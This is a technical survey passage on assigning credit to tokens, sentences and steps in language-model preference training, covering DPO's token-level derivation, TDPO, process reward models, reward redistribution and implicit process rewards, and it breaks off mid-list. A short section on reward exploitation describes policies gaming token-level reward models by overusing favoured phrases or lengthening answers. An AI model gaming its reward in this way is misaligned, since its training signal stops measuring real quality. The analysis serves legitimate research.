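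### The token-level derivation of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO again, this time treating each token as a separate choice. Let V*(s) be the most that any policy can achieve from state s, counting rewards minus the drift penalty, and let s′ be the state after adding token a. The best policy then has the same form as in the original derivation, applied to one token:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp{ [R(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)] / β }.

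A token becomes more likely if its own reward plus the value of what can follow it is high. V*(s) now does the job of the normalising constant. Taking logarithms gives

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = R(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The right-hand side is the token's advantage under the best policy, and it has the form of a shaped reward with V* as the potential. Summing the log-ratios over a response cancels every V* except the prompt's, since the value at the end is zero. The prompt's value is the same for both responses in a preference pair, so it cancels too. This leaves the ordinary DPO loss, so the new derivation changes how DPO is interpreted but not how it is trained.

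In the bleach example, take the policy described earlier as the reference model and set β = 1. V* is 0.79 before "safe", 0.71 after it, and 0 once the answer is complete. The last token of a correct answer receives the reward of 1. The log-ratio is 0.71 − 0.79 = −0.08 for "safe" and 1 + 0 − 0.71 = 0.29 for "not". The best policy writes "safe" 69 per cent of the time, down from 75, and follows it with "not" 80 per cent of the time, up from 60. The log-ratios give each token a definite credit, although only whole responses were scored. The three allocations in the earlier example would give the same log-ratios if they agreed on the total for every possible response.

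This holds only at the exact optimum. A real dataset compares a small number of responses, and the DPO loss fixes only the difference between two sums of log-ratios. If every training pair matched "safe. It is not" with an unrelated wrong answer, raising the probability of either "safe" or "not" would lower the loss. How credit is divided among the tokens in a response then depends on how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how closely the learned advantages match the true ones.

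### How strong the evidence for credit assignment is

To test this, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, then inserted errors into correct summaries. In one summary, they changed a job offer of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management position. They coloured each token by its log-ratio. The false salary and position stood out, while the other tokens changed little. The second error was still visible after the first, so the model had not just assigned low values to every token after the first error. Two more examples, with an invented knee injury and an iPhone, gave similar results.

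Three examples show that DPO can locate an error, but the researchers did not measure how many errors it finds or how many correct words it marks as wrong. They describe the results as qualitative. The inserted words were also surprising in context. Dividing by the reference model's probability corrects for some of that, but training might have lowered the probability the policy assigns to surprising words in general. Replacing words with equally surprising but correct ones would test this.

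There is also indirect evidence from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. If the log-ratios are optimal advantages, searching for a probable response under the trained policy is equivalent to searching with a reward and a value function. On 256 test prompts, keeping five partial responses improved the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse. The improvement fits the theory, but beam search could also improve summaries even if the log-ratios didn't credit each token accurately.

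Later work is less encouraging about DPO's token-level rewards. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) finds them less precise than those of a variant, DPO-BMC, although its token-level evidence is again a single pair of responses. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change considerably during training, and that the top fifth at earlier points has limited overlap with the top fifth at the end.

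*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer failure in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write database queries. After DPO, the share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0 to 19.6 per cent. In one faulty query, the model gave an exceptionally high reward to a wrong token that never appeared in the training data. The average implicit reward of the model's own queries kept rising while their accuracy fell. When the training answers included written reasoning, the share of queries that would not run fell from 7.6 to 5.1 per cent. The log-ratios have a precise meaning in theory, but these results are a reason to test them on labelled errors before relying on them to find mistakes.

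### What token-level DPO changes

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced token-level DPO (TDPO), which, despite its name, trains on ordinary preference pairs rather than labels for individual tokens. It changes how the loss controls drift from the reference model. DPO's loss uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the two responses, while TDPO's also uses the probabilities of the other tokens the model could have written at each position.

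Their derivation starts from the reference model's action values, which equal β times the log-ratio plus a normalising term. That term depends on the text so far, so it differs between the two responses and does not cancel. Subtracting the average over the reference model's possible next tokens removes it and leaves an advantage:

A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + β KL(π_ref ‖ π at s).

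Suppose the reference model gives "not" a probability of 0.6, the policy gives it 0.8, and β = 1. The KL divergence at that position is 0.10. The advantage is 0.29 + 0.10 = 0.39 for "not" and −0.69 + 0.10 = −0.59 for stopping, and these average to zero when weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty because it averages over the reference model's choices rather than the policy's. It is large when the policy gives low probability to tokens that the reference model would often use, which should help preserve variety.

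Let K be the sum of these divergences along a response. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ( u − β [K(rejected) − K(chosen)] ),

where u is the gap between implicit rewards in DPO. Zeng and colleagues had noticed that DPO makes the policy drift faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones, and the new term discourages this. But the loss also falls when K(chosen) rises, which encourages drift along the chosen response. Their second version, TDPO₂, therefore treats K(chosen) as a constant when it updates the policy, and multiplies the whole correction by a factor α, usually 0.5. With u = 0.5, β = 0.1, K(rejected) = 5 and K(chosen) = 2, the loss is 0.47 under DPO, 0.60 under the first version and 0.53 under the second.

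The methods were tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with Pythia 2.8B. Variety was measured by the entropy of 25 sampled responses, and higher entropy means more variety.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| DPO with the reversed divergence | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.92 |

Both versions of TDPO increased variety without losing accuracy, but only the second improved accuracy by much. The advantage may not carry over to newer models and tests, since *TGDPO* (2025) found TDPO's results very close to DPO's on three benchmarks of general instruction-following and conversation.

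### Sentences and steps

The definitions of state, action, value and advantage also work for larger units. A 300-token answer with 15 sentences can be one action, 15 actions or 300, depending on whether the unit is the response, the sentence or the token. If each sentence is an action, the state is the prompt plus the sentences so far. Sentences are usually easier to judge than tokens, since an annotator can say whether "It is not" is true in context but can hardly judge "not" alone. Larger units also mean dividing the credit among fewer actions. But a sentence with the right city and the wrong date gets a single reward for both.

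Finer-grained rewards are not necessarily better. *Foundations of Large Language Models* defends giving a single reward at the end because people's judgements of complete answers, though sparse, are usually informative and accurate. Dividing such a judgement among sentences adds detail that the annotator didn't provide.

Step scores can also have more than one meaning. A process reward model might predict whether a step is correct, which is a label, or how likely the solution is to succeed from that point, which is a value. A true but irrelevant line in a proof would get a good label but barely change the chance of success. If the model writing the proof usually corrects a particular mistake, the mistaken line would still get a bad label, even though it lowers the chance of success only slightly.

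## Methods for rewarding tokens, sentences and steps

To reward parts of a response, developers can ask people to judge each part, learn part scores from ordinary preference pairs, divide up the score of an existing reward model, or reuse the log-ratios of a DPO model. They must also choose how large each part should be, and some recent work favours sentences as a compromise between tokens and whole responses.

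### Human labels on spans and steps

For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), annotators read long answers and marked the passages that were irrelevant, false or incomplete. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. Each model's score goes to the last token of the passage it judges, so the reward for token t is

R_t = Σ w_k · r_k(passage ending at t) − β log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)],

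where the sum runs over the reward models and w_k is the weight on model k. If the factuality model gives a false sentence −1 and has a weight of 0.5, PPO receives −0.5 at the end of that sentence.

Process reward models score each step of a solution. Annotators mark each step as correct or incorrect, and the model learns to output a probability p that a step is correct, with a loss of −log p for correct steps and −log(1 − p) for incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) multiplies these probabilities to score a whole solution. Steps rated 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6 give 0.56, so one doubtful step lowers the whole solution's score. Choosing from 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model trained on outcome labels, though the two models' training data also differed.

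Human step labels are expensive. OpenAI's dataset contains about 800,000 of them, whereas InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses to 33,000 prompts. Koo and colleagues also say that annotators often disagree about fine-grained labels. Developers can use computation to estimate step labels without human annotators, by sampling many completions from each step and counting how many succeed.

Step scores can also help during reinforcement learning. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model averaged 48.0 per cent accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks when the reward depended only on the final answer, and 50.6 per cent when each token also received its step's score from a process reward model.

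In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) add sentence-level scores to DPO. They split responses into sentences and had GPT-4o score each sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. A 15-sentence response therefore needs 75 scores, whereas an ordinary preference pair needs one choice between two responses. Each sentence's weight is a weighted average of its five scores.

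The method then matches the best sentences of the chosen response with the worst of the rejected one. If the responses have eight and five sentences, it forms five pairs and ignores the three lowest-scoring chosen sentences. The loss for each pair of sentences is

loss = −log σ( β [s · L(chosen sentence) − s′ · L(rejected sentence)] ),

where L is the sum of a sentence's token log-ratios, and s and s′ are the two weights. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts.

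| Starting model | DPO | Sentence scores for helpfulness only | Sentence scores for all five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 29.4% | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |

The improvements are consistent but small. Each figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about two points either way, so the full method's lead of about one point over DPO could be due to chance.

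### Token scores learned from preference pairs

A cheaper approach trains a network to output a score at every token and requires only that the scores together predict which response people preferred. An early example is *Preference-Grounded Token-Level Guidance for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023). As Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, describe it, the method adds up the token scores and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the totals:

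loss = −log σ( Σ r_t(chosen) − Σ r_t(rejected) ).

This method needs no new labels and computes all the scores in a single run of the network. But the two totals do not determine how the score divides among the tokens (see the previous section).

Q-RM, a discriminative reward model published in 2025, also learns from preference pairs alone. It is a separate network from the policy and is trained to estimate the action value of each token, which gives the token scores a definite meaning. The estimates are still learned from comparisons of complete responses.

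Qiu and colleagues compared policies trained with summed token scores, a response-level score and their own sentence scores. Before correction for length, the sentence-trained policy won 53.4 per cent of comparisons against the token-trained policy and 58.5 per cent against the response-trained one. After the correction, it won 62.8 and 51.4 per cent respectively. So token scores seemed better than a response-level score before the correction, but worse after it.

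### Dividing up an existing score

Redistribution methods divide an ordinary reward model's score for a finished response among the response's tokens. They need only a rule for calculating each token's share, with no further labels or training of the reward model.

| Rule | How it measures a token's contribution |
|---|---|
| Attention | The weight that the reward model's attention gives to the token |
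| Score difference | R(text up to and including the token) − R(text before it) |
| Shapley value | The average change in score when the token appears, over all orders of revealing the tokens |
| Gradient | An estimate of the change in score if a neutral token took its place |

The attention rule comes from Chan and colleagues' attention-based credit, and RED (2025) uses score differences. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) presents SCAR, which uses Shapley values. Zhang objects to scoring partial text because reward models train on complete responses, so a fragment is unlike anything in their training data. Shapley values start from the full response instead, but calculating them exactly requires scoring every subset of its tokens. There are 32 subsets for five tokens and more than a million for 20, so practical methods approximate the values.

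In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) timed the methods on one GPU, using a 9-billion-parameter policy and a 2-billion-parameter reward model. A PPO step took 11.7 seconds with an ordinary response-level reward, 13.2 with attention-based credit and 27.0 with SCAR.

Gradients avoid the repeated scoring. Wu and colleagues' method, P2T, starts from the list of numbers e_i that represents token i in the reward model's input. It approximates the effect of replacing the token with a neutral one, e_null, by

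I_i ≈ ∇R · (e_i − e_null),

where ∇R is the gradient of the reward with respect to e_i. One forward and one backward run of the network give the estimate for every token. P2T then adds a bonus to the score R_s of the step containing the token:

R_i = R_s + η · R_s · |I_i| / Σ|I_j|.

With η = 0.5 and a step score of 1, a token with 40 per cent of the step's total influence gets 1.20, and one with 1 per cent gets 1.005. In the mathematics experiment, adding this bonus raised average accuracy from 50.6 to 53.8 per cent. That improvement is large for such a small bonus, which averages 0.005 per token in a 100-token step.

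The formula ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score, so a harmful token in a good step also gets a bonus. A version that used the sign of the change reached only 52.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative bonuses within a step may be out of balance.

Another gradient method uses the policy's own probabilities as well. In Hu, Zhu and colleagues' *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), the credit d_t estimates how much the reward would rise if training made the sampled token more likely at the expense of its alternatives. If the policy is already certain of a token, d_t is close to zero, because there is little probability left to move. For a response with T tokens and a GRPO advantage of A, token t gets the advantage

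A_t = A · T · softmax(A d_t / τ),

where τ controls how unevenly the credit falls, and the softmax turns its inputs into positive shares that add up to one. Suppose a two-token response has credits of 1 and 0, and τ = 1. If A is 1, the advantages are 1.46 and 0.54. If A is −1, they are −0.54 and −1.46, so most of the penalty falls on the token with the lower credit. The average advantage stays at A in both cases.

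### A score of 0.9 divided in two ways

Suppose the policy answers the earlier question about bleach and ammonia with "It is not safe.", and the reward model gives the answer 0.9. The answer has five tokens, including the full stop. The table splits the score among them in two ways, by attention and by score differences, using invented attention weights and partial scores. The prompt alone scores 0.

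| | It | is | not | safe | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward by attention | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Score of the text so far | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Reward by score difference | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Both rules distribute exactly 0.9 and give the largest share to "not", but they treat "is" differently. The difference rule penalises "is" because "It is" reads like the start of a wrong answer. The attention rule can only give it a positive share, because attention weights are never negative.

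A simple reinforcement learning algorithm without a value function credits each token with all the reward from that point on:

| | It | is | not | safe | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Score difference | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Under the attention rule, the first token now gets the most credit, but only because all the reward is still to come. The difference rule gives the most credit to "not", which fixed the answer. It also gives "is" a positive signal, because the rewards for later tokens outweigh its penalty. An algorithm that used only each token's own reward would make "is" less likely under the difference rule and more likely under the attention rule. The effect of a redistribution rule therefore depends on the algorithm that uses it.

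### Comparisons between redistribution rules

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on general instructions and varied only how they divided the advantage among tokens. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval, without its length correction, and on Arena-Hard.

| Division of credit | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (ordinary GRPO) | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| P2T | 36.4% | 29.7% |
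| RED | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| Direction-aware | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| Direction-aware, weights shuffled among tokens | 32.6% | 27.0% |

The shuffled version, which assigns the same weights to the wrong tokens, did worse than equal credit, so the benefit must come from placing the weights on the right tokens. RED's poor result is consistent with the concern about scoring fragments. P2T's gain on mathematics did not carry over to this test, where it used a response-level reward model instead of a process reward model.

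The direction-aware method increased GPU time by only 5.7 to 9.1 per cent. Its advantage was much smaller when training began from the instruction-tuned version of the 14-billion-parameter model. In that case, the AlpacaEval score rose from 72.8 to 73.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three runs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score rose from 21.6 to 27.1 per cent.

Koo and colleagues used PPO to compare rules for assigning reward to parts of a response. SHAP approximates Shapley values, and LIME fits a linear formula to the scores of versions of the response with parts hidden. The table shows each policy's length-corrected win rate against the model it started from.

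| Training data and policy size | Whole score at the end | Attention | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness), 7 billion | 48.7% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 54.4% |
| UltraFeedback, 3 billion | 57.6% | 61.4% | 53.8% | 59.2% |

No rule is best on both datasets, and SHAP did worse than the response-level reward on UltraFeedback. The researchers then used an automated search to try 25 weightings of the attributions and the original score. A mixture of SHAP and LIME reached 56.3 and 64.8 per cent. But the search tuned the finer-grained rewards and not the baseline, which did not beat its starting model on HH-RLHF.

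### DPO's log-ratios as rewards for PPO

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), introduced in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), gets its token rewards from a DPO model, on the theory that DPO's log-ratios act as advantages. It first trains a policy with DPO on the usual preference pairs, then freezes it and uses its log-ratios to train another policy with PPO. In its basic form, the reward for token t is

R_t = b log [π_DPO(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] − β log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)],

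where b sets the strength of the reward and β that of the drift penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.6, the DPO model 0.8 and the current policy 0.7. With b = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward is 0.29 − 0.02 = 0.27.

The formula for the optimal policy in RLHF shows what this training aims at. Summed over a response, the rewards lead to

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^(b/β).

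If b equals β, the best policy is the DPO model itself, so PPO could at most reproduce it. If b is twice β, a response that DPO made twice as likely becomes four times as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. RTO can therefore go further than DPO in the same direction, but it also amplifies DPO's mistakes. If likelihood displacement moved probability to bad responses, RTO gives those responses a positive reward.

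RTO needs no labels beyond preference pairs, but it adds a DPO training stage and requires running the frozen DPO model on every response during PPO. It outperformed PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard. RTO changes both where the reward comes from and where it is applied, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of token-level credit.

A related method, SPRO, uses the current policy's log-ratios instead of those of a frozen DPO model. In Wu and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, SPRO averaged 38.4 per cent on mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 33.5 for ordinary GRPO and 40.7 for P2T. Wu and colleagues point out that a log-ratio measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not whether a step is correct.

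### Scoring sentences

Qiu and colleagues built a reward model that scores each sentence. A separate segmentation model first finds the sentence boundaries, since full stops alone are unreliable in text with decimals or code. The reward of sentence c_i is the change in score that it causes:

r(c_i) = R(x, c_1, …, c_i) − R(x, c_1, …, c_(i−1)).

The response's score is a weighted sum of the changes in its running score, and the model trains on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. With equal weights, the intermediate scores would cancel out. For example, if the running score goes from 0 to 0.4, 1.0 and 0.7, the changes are 0.4, 0.6 and −0.3. Their plain sum is always the final score, here 0.7, so training would teach the model nothing about partial responses. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sum is 0.08 + 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.11, and changing an intermediate score changes the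 result. The model learns the weights by comparing its representation of the text so far with that of the complete response.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the base, the sentence-level model scored 2.7 points higher on RewardBench than a response-level model trained on the same data. The researchers then trained a separate 3-billion-parameter policy on each type of reward. The table shows how often the policy trained on sentence rewards beat each of the others on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

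| Opponent | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Response-level reward model | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Sentence model, total score at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Response-level model, scored after every sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |

The third row is the best test of granularity because both policies learned from the same reward model and differed only in where the reward was placed. The corrected lead of 3.4 points is about equal to the margin of error for 805 comparisons. In the last row, a model trained on whole responses scored partial ones, and the resulting policy was barely better than the starting model. This is further evidence against using raw score differences.

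Chen and colleagues' method, S2T-RLHF (sentence-to-token RLHF), instead redistributes the score of an ordinary reward model over sentences and then over tokens:

1. Replace each sentence with several variants, and record how the reward model's score and the sentence's representation change.
2. Fit a linear formula to these changes. Its coefficients form an influence vector v_i for each sentence.
3. Find positive numbers c_i for which c_i · u_i = 1, where u_i = Σ_j c_j (v_i · v_j). This condition comes from Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a gain among several parties.
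4. Give each sentence a share of the score in proportion to u_i.
5. Within each sentence, use a small network to give some tokens more weight than others, within fixed limits.

If two sentences have influence vectors at right angles with lengths of 2 and 1, the conditions give u_1 = 2 and u_2 = 1, so a score of 0.9 is split into 0.6 and 0.3. Every share is positive, so a poor sentence in a high-scoring response still gets a positive reward. The method also has to run the reward model on all the variants, which raised the time per PPO step to 21.2 seconds, 82 per cent more than ordinary RLHF.

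Chen and colleagues trained policies with PPO on HH-RLHF. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that S2T-RLHF won and lost; the rest were ties. A larger reward model judged the 9-billion-parameter policies, and GPT-4o-mini judged the others.

| Opponent | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 51.1 won, 39.5 lost | 58.1 won, 28.4 lost | 56.8 won, 29.8 lost |
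| Attention-based credit | 48.7 won, 43.8 lost | 50.9 won, 31.8 lost | 50.9 won, 31.5 lost |
| SCAR | 45.8 won, 44.1 lost | 45.6 won, 35.3 lost | 46.3 won, 35.6 lost |

On other sets of prompts, the 9-billion-parameter version sometimes lost to the token-level methods. On AdvBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, it won 44.4 per cent and lost 49.6 per cent against SCAR, for example.

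The researchers also tested each half of the method alone against ordinary RLHF. Dividing credit only among sentences won 48.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 39.1. Dividing it only among tokens won 51.4 and lost 38.8, and the full method won 53.3 and lost 38.3. These results do not support the idea that dividing credit among sentences produces a better final policy than dividing it among tokens. Chen and colleagues' argument for sentences relies more on stability, which they measured by how much PPO's objective changed from one step to the next.

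| First 1,000 steps | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.0113 | 0.0337 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0234 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0220 |
| S2T-RLHF | 0.0010 | 0.0130 |

The order agrees with their argument, but the standard deviations are much larger than the differences between the averages.

### Whether a good value function makes finer rewards unnecessary

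PPO can already give tokens different credit when the reward model scores only the finished response. At each token, it calculates a surprise, which is the reward received plus the change in the predicted value of the text:

δ_t = R_t + V(text after the token) − V(text before it).

A token's advantage is its own surprise plus the surprises of later tokens, with the next one multiplied by λ, the one after that by λ², and so on. In the earlier five-token example, the partial scores were 0 for the prompt, then 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. If the value function predicts these scores and the whole reward of 0.9 comes at the end, the surprises are 0.1, −0.4, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.1, the same as the rewards from the score-difference rule. An accurate value function therefore spreads credit across tokens as redistribution does, without changing the reward.

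The argument for redistributing rewards is that value functions are often inaccurate in practice. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) cites VinePPO's finding that standard value functions predict results poorly on reasoning tasks. If a value function predicts zero at every token, the only prediction error comes from the final reward. With λ = 0.95, which Chen and colleagues used, a token 100 places before the end then receives 0.6 per cent of that reward. Finer rewards should therefore help most early in training and in long responses.

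Three of the experiments described here, the RTO comparison and those by Koo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, test finer rewards against PPO with a value function. None proves that the gains would hold against a carefully tuned baseline. RTO changed the source of the reward as well as its placement. Koo and colleagues' baseline was weak on one dataset, and they used an automated search only for the finer rewards. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for every method, although each may need its own.

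Chen and colleagues' policies also drifted from the reference model by different amounts. Late in training, the KL divergence was 0.0084 for S2T-RLHF and 0.0052 for ordinary RLHF, and the methods that drifted further also earned more reward. Ordinary RLHF might have reached the same reward with a weaker drift penalty or more training. Ordinary RLHF could complete 1.8 steps in the time S2T-RLHF takes for one.

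GRPO and the algorithm that Qiu and colleagues used have no value function, so results from these algorithms show only that finer credit can improve on equal credit. That finding is fairly secure when each reward clearly concerns a few tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several automatic checks to reward each response. For database queries, the checks cover the format, whether the query runs and whether it returns the right data. For each check, the method runs the policy over its own response with and without the information behind that check, such as an error message, and gives more of the check's reward to the tokens whose probabilities change most. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 71.6 to 73.2 per cent, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2 points across runs. On instruction-following, another 7-billion-parameter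 model improved from 56.7 to 57.4 per cent, which is within the variation between runs.

A better test of finer rewards under PPO would tune both versions separately, give them equal computing time and compare their policies at the same distance from the reference model. It would also measure the value function's accuracy because, if the argument above is right, finer rewards should help less as its predictions improve.

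### Noisy labels

Splitting a judgement of a whole response into scores for its parts adds detail that the annotator did not provide, and Chen and colleagues argue that this amplifies noise. In one run with a high learning rate, training rewards under attention-based credit and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while those under S2T-RLHF remained fairly stable.

Most redistribution methods limit how uneven the credit can be. P2T gives every token its step's full score before adding a bonus. Hu and colleagues cap each token's weight at a multiple of the average. Raising the cap from two to four, which allows more concentrated credit, increased their AlpacaEval win rate from 41.5 to 49.6 per cent, but with a cap of eight it fell to 46.0 per cent.

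A small test by Lafuente-Mercado shows how credit can become too concentrated. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with LoRA, a common technique that trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. One rule weighted tokens by how improbable they were, another by how much they reduced the policy's uncertainty, and a third by the size of their log-ratio. On average, each rule concentrated credit as much as dividing it equally among 5 to 7 per cent of the tokens would. Giving every token equal credit produced the highest accuracy, 62.0 per cent. The three rules scored 52.0 to 60.0 per cent, and Lafuente-Mercado's own method, which weights tokens by how much the added matrices change their representations, scored 59.0. With one run per method and 200 test problems, only the largest of these gaps is likely to be meaningful.

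### More places to exploit the reward

A token-level reward model makes hundreds of predictions about a response instead of one, and a policy can learn to exploit an error in any of them. For example, if the model sums its token scores and gives common phrases slightly too much reward, the policy can increase its total reward by using those phrases more often.

In Qiu and colleagues' results, correcting for length raised the sentence-trained policy's win rate against the token-trained policy from 53.4 to 62.8 per cent, which suggests that the token-trained policy wrote longer answers. The same correction lowered the sentence-trained policy's win rate against the response-trained policy, so the sentence rewards probably encouraged longer answers too.

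Redistribution avoids part of the problem by keeping the total fixed. Under the attention and Shapley rules, a policy cannot raise its total reward by adding tokens unless the reward model scores the whole response higher. Hu and colleagues keep the average advantage fixed, and in one of their experiments the policy's answers were 498 tokens long, against 605 for ordinary GRPO. However, a fixed total does not correct errors in the original score, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method passes them on to the sentences and tokens.

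### Dependence on tokenisation

A tokenizer may treat a word as one token or split it into several. A rule that gives "unsafe" one share of credit as a single token may give "un" and "safe" different shares if the word is split, although the meaning is the same.

The gradient methods also depend on the reward model's vocabulary. Hu and colleagues' method requires the policy and the reward model to split text in the same way, which limits the choice of reward model. P2T's accuracy ranged from 50.3 to 53.8 per cent depending on which neutral token it used, and was lowest with the token that marks the end of a response. Wu and colleagues suggest that substituting this token signals to the process reward model that the response is finished, when the aim was only to remove a word.

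Sentence rewards depend less on tokenisation. Qiu and colleagues find each sentence's last character in the original text and assign the reward to the policy token that contains it, so the policy and the reward model can split the text differently. But the sentence boundaries must still be right. The smallest of their three segmentation models produced the worst policy, and the largest performed almost the same as the middle one but added 20 per cent to training time.

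## Step scores from implicit reward models

A program can easily check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but labelling every step of a solution by hand is expensive. Implicit reward models can score the steps without step labels. They use a log-ratio trained only on *outcome labels*, which record whether the final answer is correct. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this log-ratio can be split into a score for each step.

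### Training on final answers alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, call the result an *implicit process reward model*. They take the usual implicit reward of a whole solution, r = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and treat σ(r) as the probability that the solution is correct. With l = 1 for a correct answer and l = 0 for a wrong one, the cross-entropy loss is

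loss = −l · log σ(r) − (1 − l) · log [1 − σ(r)].

Suppose a solution has three steps with log-ratios of 6, −2 and 16. With β = 0.05, the steps score 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8, which add up to 1.0. The predicted probability that the answer is correct is then 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 if it is correct and 1.31 if it is wrong. Training uses only the total, but computing it also gives a score for each step.

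Training with the DPO loss also produces step scores, but it requires a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, while training with cross-entropy can use a single solution per problem.

The score of an unfinished solution, q, is the sum of its token scores so far. Yuan and colleagues prove that

q = β log { average of exp(r(x, y)/β) },

where the average runs over the ways the reference model might complete the solution. Suppose there are two equally likely completions, with rewards of 1 and −1. If β is very large, q is close to their plain average, 0. With β = 1 it is 0.43, and with β = 0.05, the value the researchers used, it is 0.97. At that setting, one good completion is enough for a high score. Even if that completion had only a 1 per cent chance, q would be 0.77.

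Rafailov and colleagues could interpret DPO's log-ratios as advantages only for the optimal policy, whereas this formula holds for any two language models. But r in the formula is the model's own reward, so if the model overrates neat but wrong solutions, its scores for unfinished solutions will reflect the same error.

### Cost and accuracy

Math-Shepherd, the main alternative that doesn't use human labels, estimates step labels from sampled completions. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version of their method.

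For these tests, they sampled eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the same model to be the scorer. Three language models attempted 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and the scorer chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem. Each solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step. The table averages the results over all nine combinations of language model and number of solutions.

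| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 39.1% |
| Probability under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same solutions | 47.8% |
| Implicit, KTO loss | 45.7% |
| Implicit, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Implicit, DPO loss | 50.4% |

The cross-entropy model did worse on its own than taking the most common answer, but weighting the votes by its scores did better than either method. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not help the DPO version, which averaged 50.1 per cent afterwards. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and another training method might work better.

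Scoring requires running both the trained model and the reference model. Compared with an ordinary scorer, this increased the total time for generating and scoring solutions by 50 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter generator, but by only 10 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter one. Leaving out the reference model when scoring did not reduce accuracy, which is less surprising given that the untrained model's probabilities already worked well.

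### PRIME: updating the scorer during reinforcement learning

Keeping an ordinary process reward model up to date with a changing policy requires new step labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid this with PRIME, which updates an implicit scorer using the outcome labels that reinforcement learning already collects:

1. Start the policy, the scorer and the reference model as copies of one language model.
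2. Sample four solutions to each problem, check the answers, and drop problems that are too easy or too hard.
3. Score each token by the log-ratio of the scorer to the reference model.
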